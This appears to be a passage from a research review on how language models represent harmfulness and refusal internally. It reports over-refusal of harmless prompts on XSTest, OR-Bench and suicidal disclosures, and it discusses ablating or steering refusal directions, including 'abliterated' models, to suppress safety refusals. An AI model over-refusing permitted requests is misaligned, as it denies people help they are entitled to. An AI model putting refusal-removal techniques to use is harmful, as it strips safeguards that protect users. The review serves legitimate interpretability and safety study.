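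If that is right, the stated reason forms after the decision and may reveal little about what caused it. But this order isn't established. Probes trained on one kind of refusal transferred unevenly to the other from the early layers onwards, so some information about the kind of refusal is present well before the final layers. The late separation marks the point where one particular difference becomes large. To show that the model had already decided by then, researchers would need an intervention that changes the early activity without changing the late activity, or the reverse.

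The angles between directions could help identify refusals that come from persona convention. Of the 11 directions, the humanizing direction is the closest to a persona-based refusal, and its cosine with the general-safety direction is only 0.23. A researcher could measure how far an unexplained refusal extends along each of these two directions and see which fits better. But the result would depend on the choice of safety direction, because the humanizing direction has a cosine of 0.59 with CoCoNot's safety direction.

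The angles help much less in separating harm recognition from surface cues, because all 11 directions come from prompts the model should refuse, and none represents an alarming word in a harmless request. The nearest comparison in Joad and colleagues uses the BR pool, the benign prompts that a model refuses. They subtracted the BC average from the BR average and compared the result with the usual difference between HR and BC. The cosine averaged about 0.10, so the model may represent refusals of benign prompts quite differently.

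That finding doesn't hold across datasets. When recomputed from 23 safe XSTest prompts that the model refused, the benign-refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.15 with the earlier benign-refusal directions, and 0.53 with the direction for harmful refusals. Inside the model, refusals of safe but alarming XSTest prompts therefore look more like refusals of harmful requests than like other mistaken refusals. The model may have judged these prompts harmful, or their alarming words may have produced similar activity without any such judgement, and the cosine would be the same either way.

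*Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post about experiments on small open models, describes two almost perpendicular directions that control refusal for different categories of harm. The researchers say they can't yet prove that geometrically distinct components have different underlying causes. The 11 directions here haven't been shown to have different causes either. Their labels are based on a person's judgment of what kind of request each prompt was, and a model could refuse two requests of the same kind for different reasons.

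## Probes that read harmfulness and refusal separately

Joad and colleagues found all their directions by comparing prompts a model refused with prompts it answered, so the directions can't show whether a model that refuses a question about a Python process also represents the question as harmful. That requires a separate measurement of harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025. They examined a model's activity at two token positions in the same prompt and found that activity at one position mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, and at the other whether the model will refuse it.

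### Two positions in one prompt

The first position is the last token of the user's instruction. The second is the last of the post-instruction tokens, the few template tokens that end the prompt just before the reply begins. A token can draw on everything before it, so the model has the complete request at both positions. Any difference between them comes from what the model computes over the template tokens, which add no information about the request.

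Zhao and colleagues collected plain instructions, with no jailbreak wording, for all four pools: harmful-refused (HR), harmful-complied (HC), benign-refused (BR) and benign-complied (BC). They averaged the activations for HR and for BC to find the centres of two clusters, μ_HR and μ_BC, and measured which centre the other prompts were closer to in each layer. One version of their measure is a difference between two cosines:

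s(x) = cos(x, μ_HR) − cos(x, μ_BC)

A positive score means that the activation x is closer to the refused harmful prompts. Suppose μ_HR is (0.6, 0.8) and μ_BC is (1, 0). The activation (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.96 with μ_HR and 0.80 with μ_BC, so its score is 0.96 − 0.80 = +0.16. For (0.96, 0.28), the cosines are 0.80 and 0.96, so the score is −0.16.

The model's mistakes show what these clusters reflect: if it is harm, HC prompts should land near HR and BR prompts near BC, and if it is refusal, the reverse. In the chat models the authors tested, which included Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, the answer depended on the position:

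| Prompts | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complies (HC) | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless, but the model refuses (BR) | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

They repeated the measurement at the other post-instruction tokens and at the tokens just before the end of the instruction. The last token of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matches their harmfulness in every model. The pattern is rather delicate, since it disappears in at least one model when the measurement moves by a single token.

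### Refused prompts that look harmless

The bottom row of the table helps diagnose refusals of harmless prompts. If, at the end of the instruction, the model's activations resemble those for other harmless prompts, the model seems not to represent the prompt as harmful, and something other than harm recognition must have caused the refusal. The cause could be a surface cue or a persona convention, and the measurement doesn't distinguish them.

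A low harm reading is potentially more useful than a high one because it could rule out harm recognition as the cause of the refusal. But it does so only if the probe would have detected harm recognition had it been present, and there are several ways the probe might miss it.

The score is relative. If the harmless cluster is at 0 and the harmful cluster is at 10 on a scale of represented harm, and the model refuses anything above 3, then a prompt at 4 is closer to the harmless cluster but its represented harm is still enough to cause a refusal. The published curves also describe groups of prompts, and a group on the harmless side can include prompts that are not.

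The model might also represent a kind of harm that the average cluster captures poorly. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a forum post about a family of open models, also reports that subcategories of harm share some structure but don't converge on a single direction.

Zhao and colleagues also raise the possibility that the clusters at the end of the prompt still reflect harm, and that the model has misjudged some requests by then. If so, the model represents a refused harmless prompt as harmless when the instruction ends, comes to represent it as dangerous over the next few tokens, and refuses because of that perceived harm.

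The Qwen experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* counts against this. Harmless prompts with alarming words had an average harm score of only 0.225, and the model refused 59% of them. Even if every answered prompt had scored zero, the refused ones could have averaged at most 0.38 (0.225 divided by 0.59), far below the harmful prompts. The probe used the last token of the whole prompt, so the model apparently hadn't changed its assessment by then. The evidence is weaker than the gap suggests, though, because the same probe averaged only 0.49 on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which are phrased differently from its training data.

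This result also makes the division between the two positions less sharp. A trained probe could still detect harm at the end of the prompt, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, distances between clusters mostly follow refusal. Both kinds of information may therefore be available at that position.

### The reply inversion task

Distances between clusters are only correlational evidence, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the models. They computed a harmfulness direction by difference-in-means at the last token of the instruction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to harmless prompts made the models refuse. Ordinary steering therefore didn't distinguish the two directions, and they needed a task in which adding each one would produce a different reply.

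Their solution was to ask the model about the request instead of asking it to carry the request out. The reply inversion task describes what the user wants to do, asks whether the prompt could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that represents the request as harmful should now give the agreeable answer. These are the results that Zhao and colleagues give in their conference slides:

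| Request in the question | Without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

There is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of how harmful a request is. The same vector makes a model refuse an ordinary request and answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request is dangerous. If the vector only promoted refusal words, the model would have answered "No" to that question, and if it only promoted agreement, the model would not have refused the request.

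The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" in the top row to mean that the model still judges the cake harmless. But "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request and also resembles a refusal. If the refusal direction just makes "No" more likely, the model would give that answer whether or not its judgement had changed.

The bottom row suggests that this happens. There the refusal direction turns a correct "Certainly" into "No", so the model denies that a harmful request could cause harm. A vector that added harm, or one that had no effect on this task, would have left the answer at "Certainly". The paper concludes that the refusal direction directly triggers words that express refusal, which seems right. The result shows that the refusal direction isn't just another harmfulness direction. But the top row can't show whether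 the model's judgement stayed the same, because a strong push towards "No" would hide a change.

Swapping the answers is the obvious control: the model would say "No" if the prompt could cause harm and "Certainly" if it could not. A simple calculation shows what this would add. Let H be how strongly the model represents the request as harmful, with negative values for harmless, and let W be any push towards the word "No" regardless of its meaning. The log-odds of "No" over "Certainly" are then:

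- Original answers: L₁ = W − H
- Swapped answers: L₂ = W + H

So H = (L₂ − L₁)/2 and W = (L₁ + L₂)/2, and the two versions together separate judgement from wording. Suppose a harmless request has H = −4 and refusal steering contributes W = 6. If steering does not change the judgement, L₁ is 10 and L₂ is 2. If steering also raises H to +4, L₁ is 2 and L₂ is 10. All four values are positive, so the model answers "No" every time. Swapping the answers would therefore help only if the researchers also measured each answer's probability.

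Zhao and colleagues describe no swapped version in their slides, project page or forum post. A reader of the post raised a related problem, that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. In reply, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" they had plotted for this task was the rate of "No" answers. They said "refusal direction" was mainly a functional name and acknowledged that the direction may promote refusal words instead of a general concept of declining. They expected that without the forced choice, some replies would ignore the question and decline, while others would amount to "No".

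Neutral answers such as A and B would remove the ambiguity, but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that telling a model to answer with a single letter makes it much less likely to refuse.

As another control, a researcher could add the refusal direction and then measure harmfulness with a probe at a later layer, instead of relying on the model's verbal answer. If the probe's harmfulness reading stayed low on harmless prompts while the model refused them, that would support the paper's claim much more directly than an unchanged "No".

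### How much of the difference comes from position

In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular. But Zhao and colleagues took the two directions from different tokens, one at the end of the instruction and the other at the end of the template. The model processes these positions differently whatever the request is, which could explain some of the angle.

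*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. In each of four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer computed two directions in the same layer from prompts he had labelled harmful or harmless. The first used the highest value that each number in the activation reached across the prompt's tokens, and the second used only the activation at the last token of the whole prompt. The two directions were 73° apart on average, a cosine of about 0.29, although the labels were identical.

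This isn't a pure test of position, because taking the highest value also differs in other ways from using one token. The last-token direction is also built the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so some of the 73° may reflect the difference between harm and refusal. Still, a small cosine between directions from different positions is weak evidence that they represent different things. Computing both directions at both positions, from all four pools of prompts, would separate the effect of position from the difference between harm and refusal.

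Llorente-Saguer also tested each direction on the activations meant for the other and got AUROC scores between 0.91 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both directions therefore carry information about harm in both places, despite the wide angle between them. After he removed the last-token direction from the activations, harm was still almost as easy to detect from the rest of the prompt. If a model still refuses after an experimenter ablates one harmfulness direction, harm may still have played a part, because the ablation could easily have left another harmfulness direction in place.

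*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* describes a low cosine that was misleading for a different reason. An early version of the analysis used XSTest and found a cosine of about 0.1 between a direction for harmful content and one for refusal. This was taken as evidence that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but the claim was withdrawn after a test that varied harm and alarming words independently. On XSTest, refusal differs from harm mainly when the model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the "refusal" direction had partly captured the alarming wording. Zhao and colleagues' value of 0.1 comes from other prompts and another model and may have a different explanation, but the similarity is a reason to interpret it cautiously.

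The finding that researchers can extract separate harmfulness and refusal directions looks fairly general. *HARC* (2026) reports such directions in five model families, at both prompt and response tokens. It is still uncertain how far the angle between the two directions measures a difference in meaning.

### Latent Guard, and harm readings in models that no longer refuse

Zhao and colleagues turned their harm measurement into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request according to which cluster its activation is closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The largest reported gap was on persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with arguments for answering it. Using Qwen2's activations, Latent Guard classified 75% of these prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

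The persuasion prompts are all harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on them. Latent Guard's score is informative only because it also did well on harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. Together, the two results show that Qwen2's activations often contain better information about harm than its own refusals or a dedicated classifier provides.

A good detector is not necessarily a good diagnostic tool, however. Zhao and colleagues scored Latent Guard against the actual harmfulness of each request, whereas a diagnosis depends on how the model represents the request, which may be wrong. If a model represents the Python question as a threat to somebody's life, a harmful reading counts as an error for Latent Guard even though it correctly describes the model's representation. Training a probe to match human labels more accurately could even make it worse at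 finding such mistakes, because training would favour whatever information in the activations best predicts the labels, whether or not the model uses it.

Two experiments show that harmfulness can remain readable inside a model that no longer refuses. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which reversed the refusals but had little effect on the internal harm readings. Llorente-Saguer examined "abliterated" models, whose weights other people had edited to remove the refusal direction. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts detected harm in these models with an AUROC within 0.003 of that in the ordinary chat versions. It also worked in base models, which have had no chat training. In three of the four model families, a direction fitted to the base model lost at most 0.010 AUROC when applied to the chat version.

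This is reassuring for anyone building a monitor, but it limits what we can infer about a refusal from a high harm reading. An ordinary chat model and its abliterated copy can have almost the same reading for a prompt that only the ordinary model refuses.

Low readings also have a practical limit, because the direction misses some harmful prompts. The average AUROC across Llorente-Saguer's 12 models was 0.982, but when he set the cut-off so that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it, the direction missed 20% of harmful ones. For someone diagnosing a single refusal, this miss rate is more relevant than the AUROC, because a refusal where the direction missed the harm looks exactly like one where the model didn't recognize any.

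### Holding harm fixed and reading the decision

If harm and refusal are separate, comparing prompts that differ only in the model's decision should isolate refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) builds a steering vector this way. Using only harmful prompts, it subtracts the average activation for those the model answered (HC) from the average for those it refused (HR). Features common to harmful prompts should mostly cancel out.

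*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested how well such a direction distinguishes refusals from answers. Under one fixed condition, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 harmful prompts and complied with 29. The author computed the difference between the two groups and scored it on prompts held out from the calculation. The scores use AUC, which is the same measure as AUROC:

| What predicts the decision | AUC |
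|---|---|
| Direction from refused minus answered harmful prompts | 0.65 |
| The ordinary harm direction | 0.64 |
| Best single direction at any layer and any of four token positions | 0.73 |
| Probe using the whole activation | about 0.85 |

The first two rows are nearly equal, although the directions are almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.06. So the prompts that the model represented as more harmful were somewhat more likely to be refused, even though every prompt in the set was harmful. Restricting a comparison to harmful prompts therefore doesn't control for the degree of harm. A vector like ALTSTEER's may still partly encode harmfulness if the prompts a model refuses are more harmful on average.

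The full probe did better because it could combine information from many directions. Its advantage over the best single direction was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.33. The interval is wide because there were only 70 prompts, and it is hard to evaluate a probe on that few when it has far more weights than training examples. The best direction's score of 0.73 overstates how well single directions do, because it is the maximum over a large search. The gap appeared in four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, where it ranged from 0.06 to 0.12. It did not appear in SmolLM2-1.7B, where a single direction predicted the decision about as well as the full probe.

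In the Qwen models at least, the decision whether to refuse seems to be spread over several directions, so a researcher who measures only one will miss part of it. But even a perfect probe would only predict whether the model refuses. Its weights would reflect anything that differs between the prompts the model refuses and those it answers, including degree of harm, topic and wording, so a high score for a new prompt wouldn't identify which of these was responsible.

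### Why a readable signal may have no effect

How easily a probe can read a signal depends on different quantities from how much the signal affects a refusal. Suppose that refused and answered prompts differ by an average gap of Δ along some direction, that each group has a spread (standard deviation) of σ, and that later layers add w points to the refusal score for each unit along the direction. If both groups follow a bell curve, then:

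- Readability: AUC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- Effect of removing the gap: wΔ points.

A signal with a gap of 4, a spread of 1 and w = 0 has an AUC of 0.998, but removing the gap doesn't change the refusal score. Another signal, with a gap of 1, a spread of 1 and w = 5, has an AUC of only 0.76, but removing the gap lowers the refusal score by 5 points. A researcher who chose the signal with the higher AUC would choose the one that has no effect on refusal. Training a probe involves only Δ and σ, so even a very accurate probe can't provide an estimate of w, which requires intervening on the signal.

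*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer. The models' activations contained a readable signal that the question was unanswerable, but the models mostly failed to use it and often answered anyway. The direction for this signal was nearly perpendicular to the directions for safety refusals. The paper describes this as a routing failure, in which the process that produces refusals isn't set up to use the available information.

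Adding more of the unanswerability direction did change how likely the models were to acknowledge the problem, so the signal can affect the reply when a researcher changes it strongly. It may still have little influence at its natural strength. Zhao and colleagues' steering results leave the same question open. Adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals, so a representation of harm can cause refusal in those models. Whether it did so for a particular prompt depends on how much harm the model represented on that prompt, and on whether the model would still have refused without that representation.

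### Three vectors in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and this is another possible cause of a refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that the final decision varied much less when the chain of thought was fixed. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether the model refused. Ablating refusal directions made the models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in chat models without reasoning and damaged the models' general abilities.

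*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) looked for separate signals in GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The authors steered the model's activations and also replaced its chain of thought with reasoning they had written. They report three separable directions in the residual stream, with different effects:

| Vector | What it tracks | Effect of steering |
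|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How harmful the request seems before any reasoning | Smooth changes in behaviour, but weaker general abilities at high strength |
| Mismatch | Whether the chain of thought fits the prompt | Abrupt compliance in one direction, self-doubt and repeated loops of reasoning in the other |
| Refusal | Whether the model refuses | Brittle: the model reasons endlessly without reaching a reply |

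The refusal vector separated its two groups of prompts better than either of the other vectors, but it was the least useful for controlling the model. A researcher who judged the vectors by probe accuracy alone would have picked it as the main mechanism. The harmful vector separated its prompts less well but gave a graded response, which is closer to what one would expect from a signal the model actually uses.

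The refusal vector may still play a causal role even though steering with it was brittle. Steering may push the activations into a state the model never normally reaches, which might cause the endless reasoning. Smaller changes, or swapping in activations from real refusals, could produce different results. The result does show that high readability did not predict how the model would respond to steering.

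In the paper's interpretation, refusal in this model comes from an interaction between an early assessment of harmfulness and the explicit reasoning, with the mismatch signal affecting how far the reasoning can override the early assessment. Changing the mismatch signal and the chain of thought together had effects on some prompts that neither change had alone, which supports this interpretation. This resembles the gated version of the toy model.

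The chain of thought also makes a harm reading at the end of the prompt less informative. In a chat model without reasoning, only the template tokens come between that reading and the reply, whereas in GPT-OSS-120B the whole chain of thought does. A request could look harmless when the instruction ends and harmful during the reasoning, or the reverse. To attribute the refusal to harm recognition, a researcher would have to measure the harm signal throughout the chain of thought, then change it while keeping the written reasoning fixed.

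## Over-refusal and matched prompts as tests for surface cues

Matched prompts separate harm from alarming words before the model runs. A researcher makes the smallest edit to a request that either removes the harm and keeps the alarming words, as in the Python question, or removes those words and keeps the harm.

If a model refuses the harmless Python question, a request does not have to be harmful for the model to refuse it. If the model refuses a dangerous request but answers it when it is reworded in bland language, the harm was not enough to cause a refusal without the original wording. We can't tell from either result whether the words caused the refusal directly or through the model's representation of harm.

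### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest's safe prompts cover ten types, with 25 prompts each. Some types, such as words with two meanings ("coke") and figures of speech, test wording fairly directly. Others test more than wording. For example, a request for James Bond's social security number is harmless because he doesn't exist, but a model could refuse it after correctly recognizing a request for private information. When Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it fully refused 52% of the prompts about fictional characters' private details and none of those with double meanings or figures of speech. An overall over-refusal rate can therefore combine different faults.

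Some of the replies also suggest that the model had understood the prompt. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in safe contexts such as video games. Asked about killing someone in Call of Duty, it declined to advise on killing "whether in a video game or in real life". It may have refused because of the word "kill" despite the context, or because it treated virtual killing as harmful.

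By 2024, newer models such as Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder set, *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write toxic requests in ten categories and rewrite each one into five harmless requests that other models might refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. *OR-Bench* contains 80,000 supposedly safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, plus 600 toxic prompts for comparison.

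OR-Bench is good for measuring how often models over-refuse, but less good for finding out why, because its rewrites change much more than the harm and so aren't matched pairs. Its labels are also least reliable in the hard subset, where they matter most. The voting panel passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe, and Cui and colleagues work through an example in which 1.8% of the accepted prompts are toxic. In a set of 80,000, that would be 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. They say the true number is lower because the example assumes too many toxic prompts at the start. But the hard subset was chosen by picking prompts that models refuse, which would concentrate the toxic ones there, so some of those refusals may be correct.

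### Changing one word in a fixed request

Zhang and colleagues used a more tightly controlled design, appending every word from 24 pairs to each of 96 prompts. Each pair matched a harm word with a neutral word of similar length. Subtracting the neutral word's activation from the harm word's cancels the effects of the request's topic and of appending any word at all. Averaging these differences gives a direction for the effect of harm words.

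The direction affects refusal in all eight models. Subtracting it at 1.5 times its natural size removed 41% to 92% of the extra refusals caused by inserted harm words, and adding it to unaltered prompts created refusals. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that alarming words cause refusals even when they are irrelevant to the request.

The words may still affect refusal through the model's representation of harm. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model studied most closely, direct attention to the word supplied only 1% of the shift at the end of the prompt, while MLPs in late layers supplied 73%. A lot of processing happens between the word and the refusal, and some of it could be an assessment of harm.

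The replies suggest such an assessment. When the researchers appended the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, the refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the reply treated the stray word as part of the request. The model may therefore have misunderstood the request and represented the misunderstood version as harmful. The yoga example is a reason for caution, because a model can also give such an explanation when something else caused the refusal.

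In a separate chat, Zhang and colleagues also told the model that someone had inserted a word into the prompt by accident and asked it to name the word. Inserting the word raised refusals by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position, even on prompts where the model almost always named the right word.

In the opposite edit, they replaced the most influential word in harmful prompts with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, so the models' correct refusals also depend partly on wording. For a quarter of these prompts, no such synonym existed. Some harms are hard to name without alarming words, so matched prompts can't fully separate harm from wording.

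### Ordinary tasks with alarming text

Models can also over-refuse when asked to do a routine task on alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas into French. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied these refusals in Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decoding ciphers and answering questions from a supplied text. They counted any refusal of a harmless task as over-refusal, whatever the text contained.

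They computed one direction for harmful refusals and another for over-refusals, each time subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts that the model answered. At layer 17 the two directions partly overlapped, with a cosine of 0.41.

They also measured how the activations cluster using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group and runs from −1 to 1. Grouping prompts by task gave a score of 0.45 at layer 12, while grouping them within each task by whether the model refused gave at most 0.17. Over-refused translation requests therefore sit among the translation requests the model answered, not with the refused harmful prompts.

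The paper presents this as evidence that over-refusal depends on the task. But the translation prompts all contain the same instruction, which moves their activations a long way in the same direction. A much smaller shift along a harm direction could still determine whether the model refuses, and the clusters would look the same.

Removing the harmful-refusal direction cut harmful refusals from 68% to 20% in one test. A second test included over-refusals and compared this global ablation with steering that applies a different correction for each task:

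| Intervention | Over-refusals | Harmful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Global refusal direction removed | 25% | 20% |
| Task-conditioned steering | 0% | 30% |

Global ablation cut refusals of harmful requests by 45 percentage points and over-refusals by 30. These are relative reductions of 69% and 55%, so the difference is modest. Task-conditioned steering is clearly better at correcting over-refusals, though it also stopped more than half of the correct refusals. Its success suggests that the correction needs to vary between tasks, but gives little evidence about whether a word or a judgement of harm caused the original refusals.

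The geometric results are also narrower than they first appear. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis. When Maskey and colleagues extended the dataset to 12 tasks, the cosine between the two directions was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B, so the two kinds of refusal are nearly the same in Gemma by this measure. The authors acknowledge that they have established the task-dependent geometry only for Llama and have weaker evidence for other models.

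These prompts also make it harder to tell whether a refusal came from a surface cue or from mistaken harm recognition. A model that refuses to translate the question about chlorine gas may have correctly represented the quoted question as dangerous. Its mistake would then be to treat translating the question as dangerous too. XSTest's question about a Python process contains no dangerous text, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

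### Probes that learn the wording

Maskey and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests, and the probes' accuracy was close to perfect from the first layer. They warn against concluding that the model separates its mistaken refusals from its correct ones that early. The two groups of prompts came from different datasets and used different words, so the probes may have learned only the difference in wording.

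The probe's success at the first layer makes this warning convincing, because by then the model has had only one attention step to combine the words of the prompt, which is very little processing for a judgement about harm. A separate probe could already identify the task with 80% accuracy at that layer, because each task has its own standard instruction. The harmful group included rephrasing requests and the over-refusals did not, so the instruction alone partly distinguished the two groups. The accuracy of the probe separating these groups also started near its maximum, so it had little room to rise if later layers added a distinction based on meaning.

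Two simple controls can test for this problem. Comparing the probe with a classifier that only counts words can show how much of the probe's accuracy requires a language model, and testing the probe on prompts from a dataset it wasn't trained on can show whether it depends on the wording of its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied both controls to probes that detect malicious requests.

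The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but classifiers using only words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The probes did badly on unfamiliar datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. Even probes at the first layer scored 94 to 98% on familiar data in three models, much as in Maskey and colleagues' experiment.

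Wang and colleagues then made matched prompts to find out what the probes had learned. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". It then paraphrased these harmless versions to change their format too. The table gives the probes' accuracy on prompts from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests:

| Model | Original prompts | Harm removed, format kept | Harm removed, format changed |
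|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The prompts in the middle column are harmless, so 20.6% accuracy means the probe flagged 79.4% of them as malicious. Changing the format mostly corrected this. The probes had evidently learned how malicious requests in their training data were phrased. They also flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which shows that they had learned alarming vocabulary too.

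This is a serious problem when diagnosing a refusal with such a probe. A high harm score for the Python question could mean that the model represented the question as harmful, or that the probe reacted to the word "kill", as the model is suspected of doing.

A model can represent harm well even if a probe performs badly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models they tested understand harm and the probes fail to find it, because the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether prompts were safe. That may be right, but the reported scores cover only the original datasets, which a classifier based on word counts also separates well. Asking the models about the edited prompts would be a better test, since "How to make a bread" is harmless but has the format of a malicious request.

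The 7.5% accuracy also overstates how much information the probe lost. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, and harmful prompts from a new dataset could all score below it while still scoring above harmless ones. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoided this problem by measuring AUC, which depends only on the ranking. They trained probes on 13 datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC for HarmBench was 0.81, which is far from perfect but well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Training on more datasets probably also helped.

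Adding a short instruction to classify the message raised that figure to 0.91. Across datasets, the instruction worked about as well when the classes were called "malicious" and "benign" as when they were called "A" and "B". David and Fomin argue that trigger words therefore can't explain the improvement, because the A/B instruction contains none. But the requests still contain alarming words, and the instruction could have made those easier for the probe to detect. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect true harmfulness. They also cite earlier work by Fomin, in which dataset-specific SAE features did not causally explain the drop on unfamiliar data, so shortcuts of that kind may not be the whole problem.

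Better training data would make a probe less reliant on surface cues. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) used a language model to rewrite each refusable request in the style of a harmless one, and each harmless request in the style of a refusable one. It also kept similar prompts together when dividing the data into training and test sets. A probe then can't rely on style alone. It could still rely on alarming nouns that remain after the rewriting, so its training data should also include harmless prompts with alarming words.

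The wording problem affects low harm readings less than high ones. If the harm probe in the earlier Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment had learned to detect frightening words, it would have given high scores to the harmless prompts that contained them, but it gave them low scores. The probe could still be sensitive to other aspects of phrasing.

### Refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts

A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may use the same words as someone seeking dangerous information, even though they aren't asking for any. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the general refusal mechanism causes models to refuse such messages. They computed refusal directions from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm.

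The activations' extent along these directions predicted which disclosures a model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset. The researchers then ablated the direction in these two models. The results below are for Reddit posts, in a sample that they had enriched with posts the model refused:

| Share of replies | Phi-4-mini, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
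|---|---|---|
| Any refusal, including failure to engage | 35.3% → 18.6% | 34.0% → 0.3% |
| Explicit refusal | 19.7% → 0.5% | 18.6% → 0.0% |
| Names the risk of suicide or self-harm | 49.8% → 38.4% | 73.7% → 52.6% |
| Contains at least one flagged risk | 44.7% → 71.4% | 48.2% → 71.9% |

With a random direction ablated, about 31% of each model's replies were still refusals. The general refusal mechanism therefore drives these refusals, at least the explicit ones.

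Suppressing the refusal direction made the replies worse. The share with a flagged risk, such as inattention to the person's distress or inaccurate information, rose in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the other. A language model did the scoring, and a reply that engages with the person has more content that could be wrong, but that doesn't explain why the replies named the risk of suicide less often. The refusal direction may carry some information about danger, which ablation would remove along with the refusal.

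Instructions written with clinicians worked much better, reducing both refusals and flagged risks. When the researchers restored the refusal signal that these instructions had suppressed in Phi-4-mini, refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies contained a flagged risk. Most of the improvement in quality therefore didn't come from suppressing refusal.

Goel and colleagues say that their results don't establish that models interpret disclosures as harmful requests. The refusal direction would respond in the same way whether the model misjudged the message as harmful or reacted to a suicide-related word. They also found that giving Llama labels describing the suicidal themes in a Reddit post reduced refusals from 12.9% to 1.2%, though flagged risks rose. If recognizing suicidal content were enough to make the model refuse, refusals should have stayed high.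 The labels may instead have helped the model recognize the message as a disclosure, but they also changed the format of the prompt, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Models with a known reason to refuse

None of these studies can check its diagnosis, because nobody knows the true cause of a refusal in an ordinary chat model. Researchers could instead train a model to refuse for a known reason and test whether their methods identify it.

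*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares models trained to refuse in three ways: imitating example replies, adding written reasoning before the decision, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a method called ORPO. The design is reasonable for studying how training affects the components that produce refusals, but poor for checking whether a tool has correctly identified why a model refused. Each method could teach a model to recognize harm or to match words, and the researchers don't control which it learns. Differences between ORPO and the other methods could also come from the data, because the main dataset had 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO needed paired replies and used 11,179 prompts.

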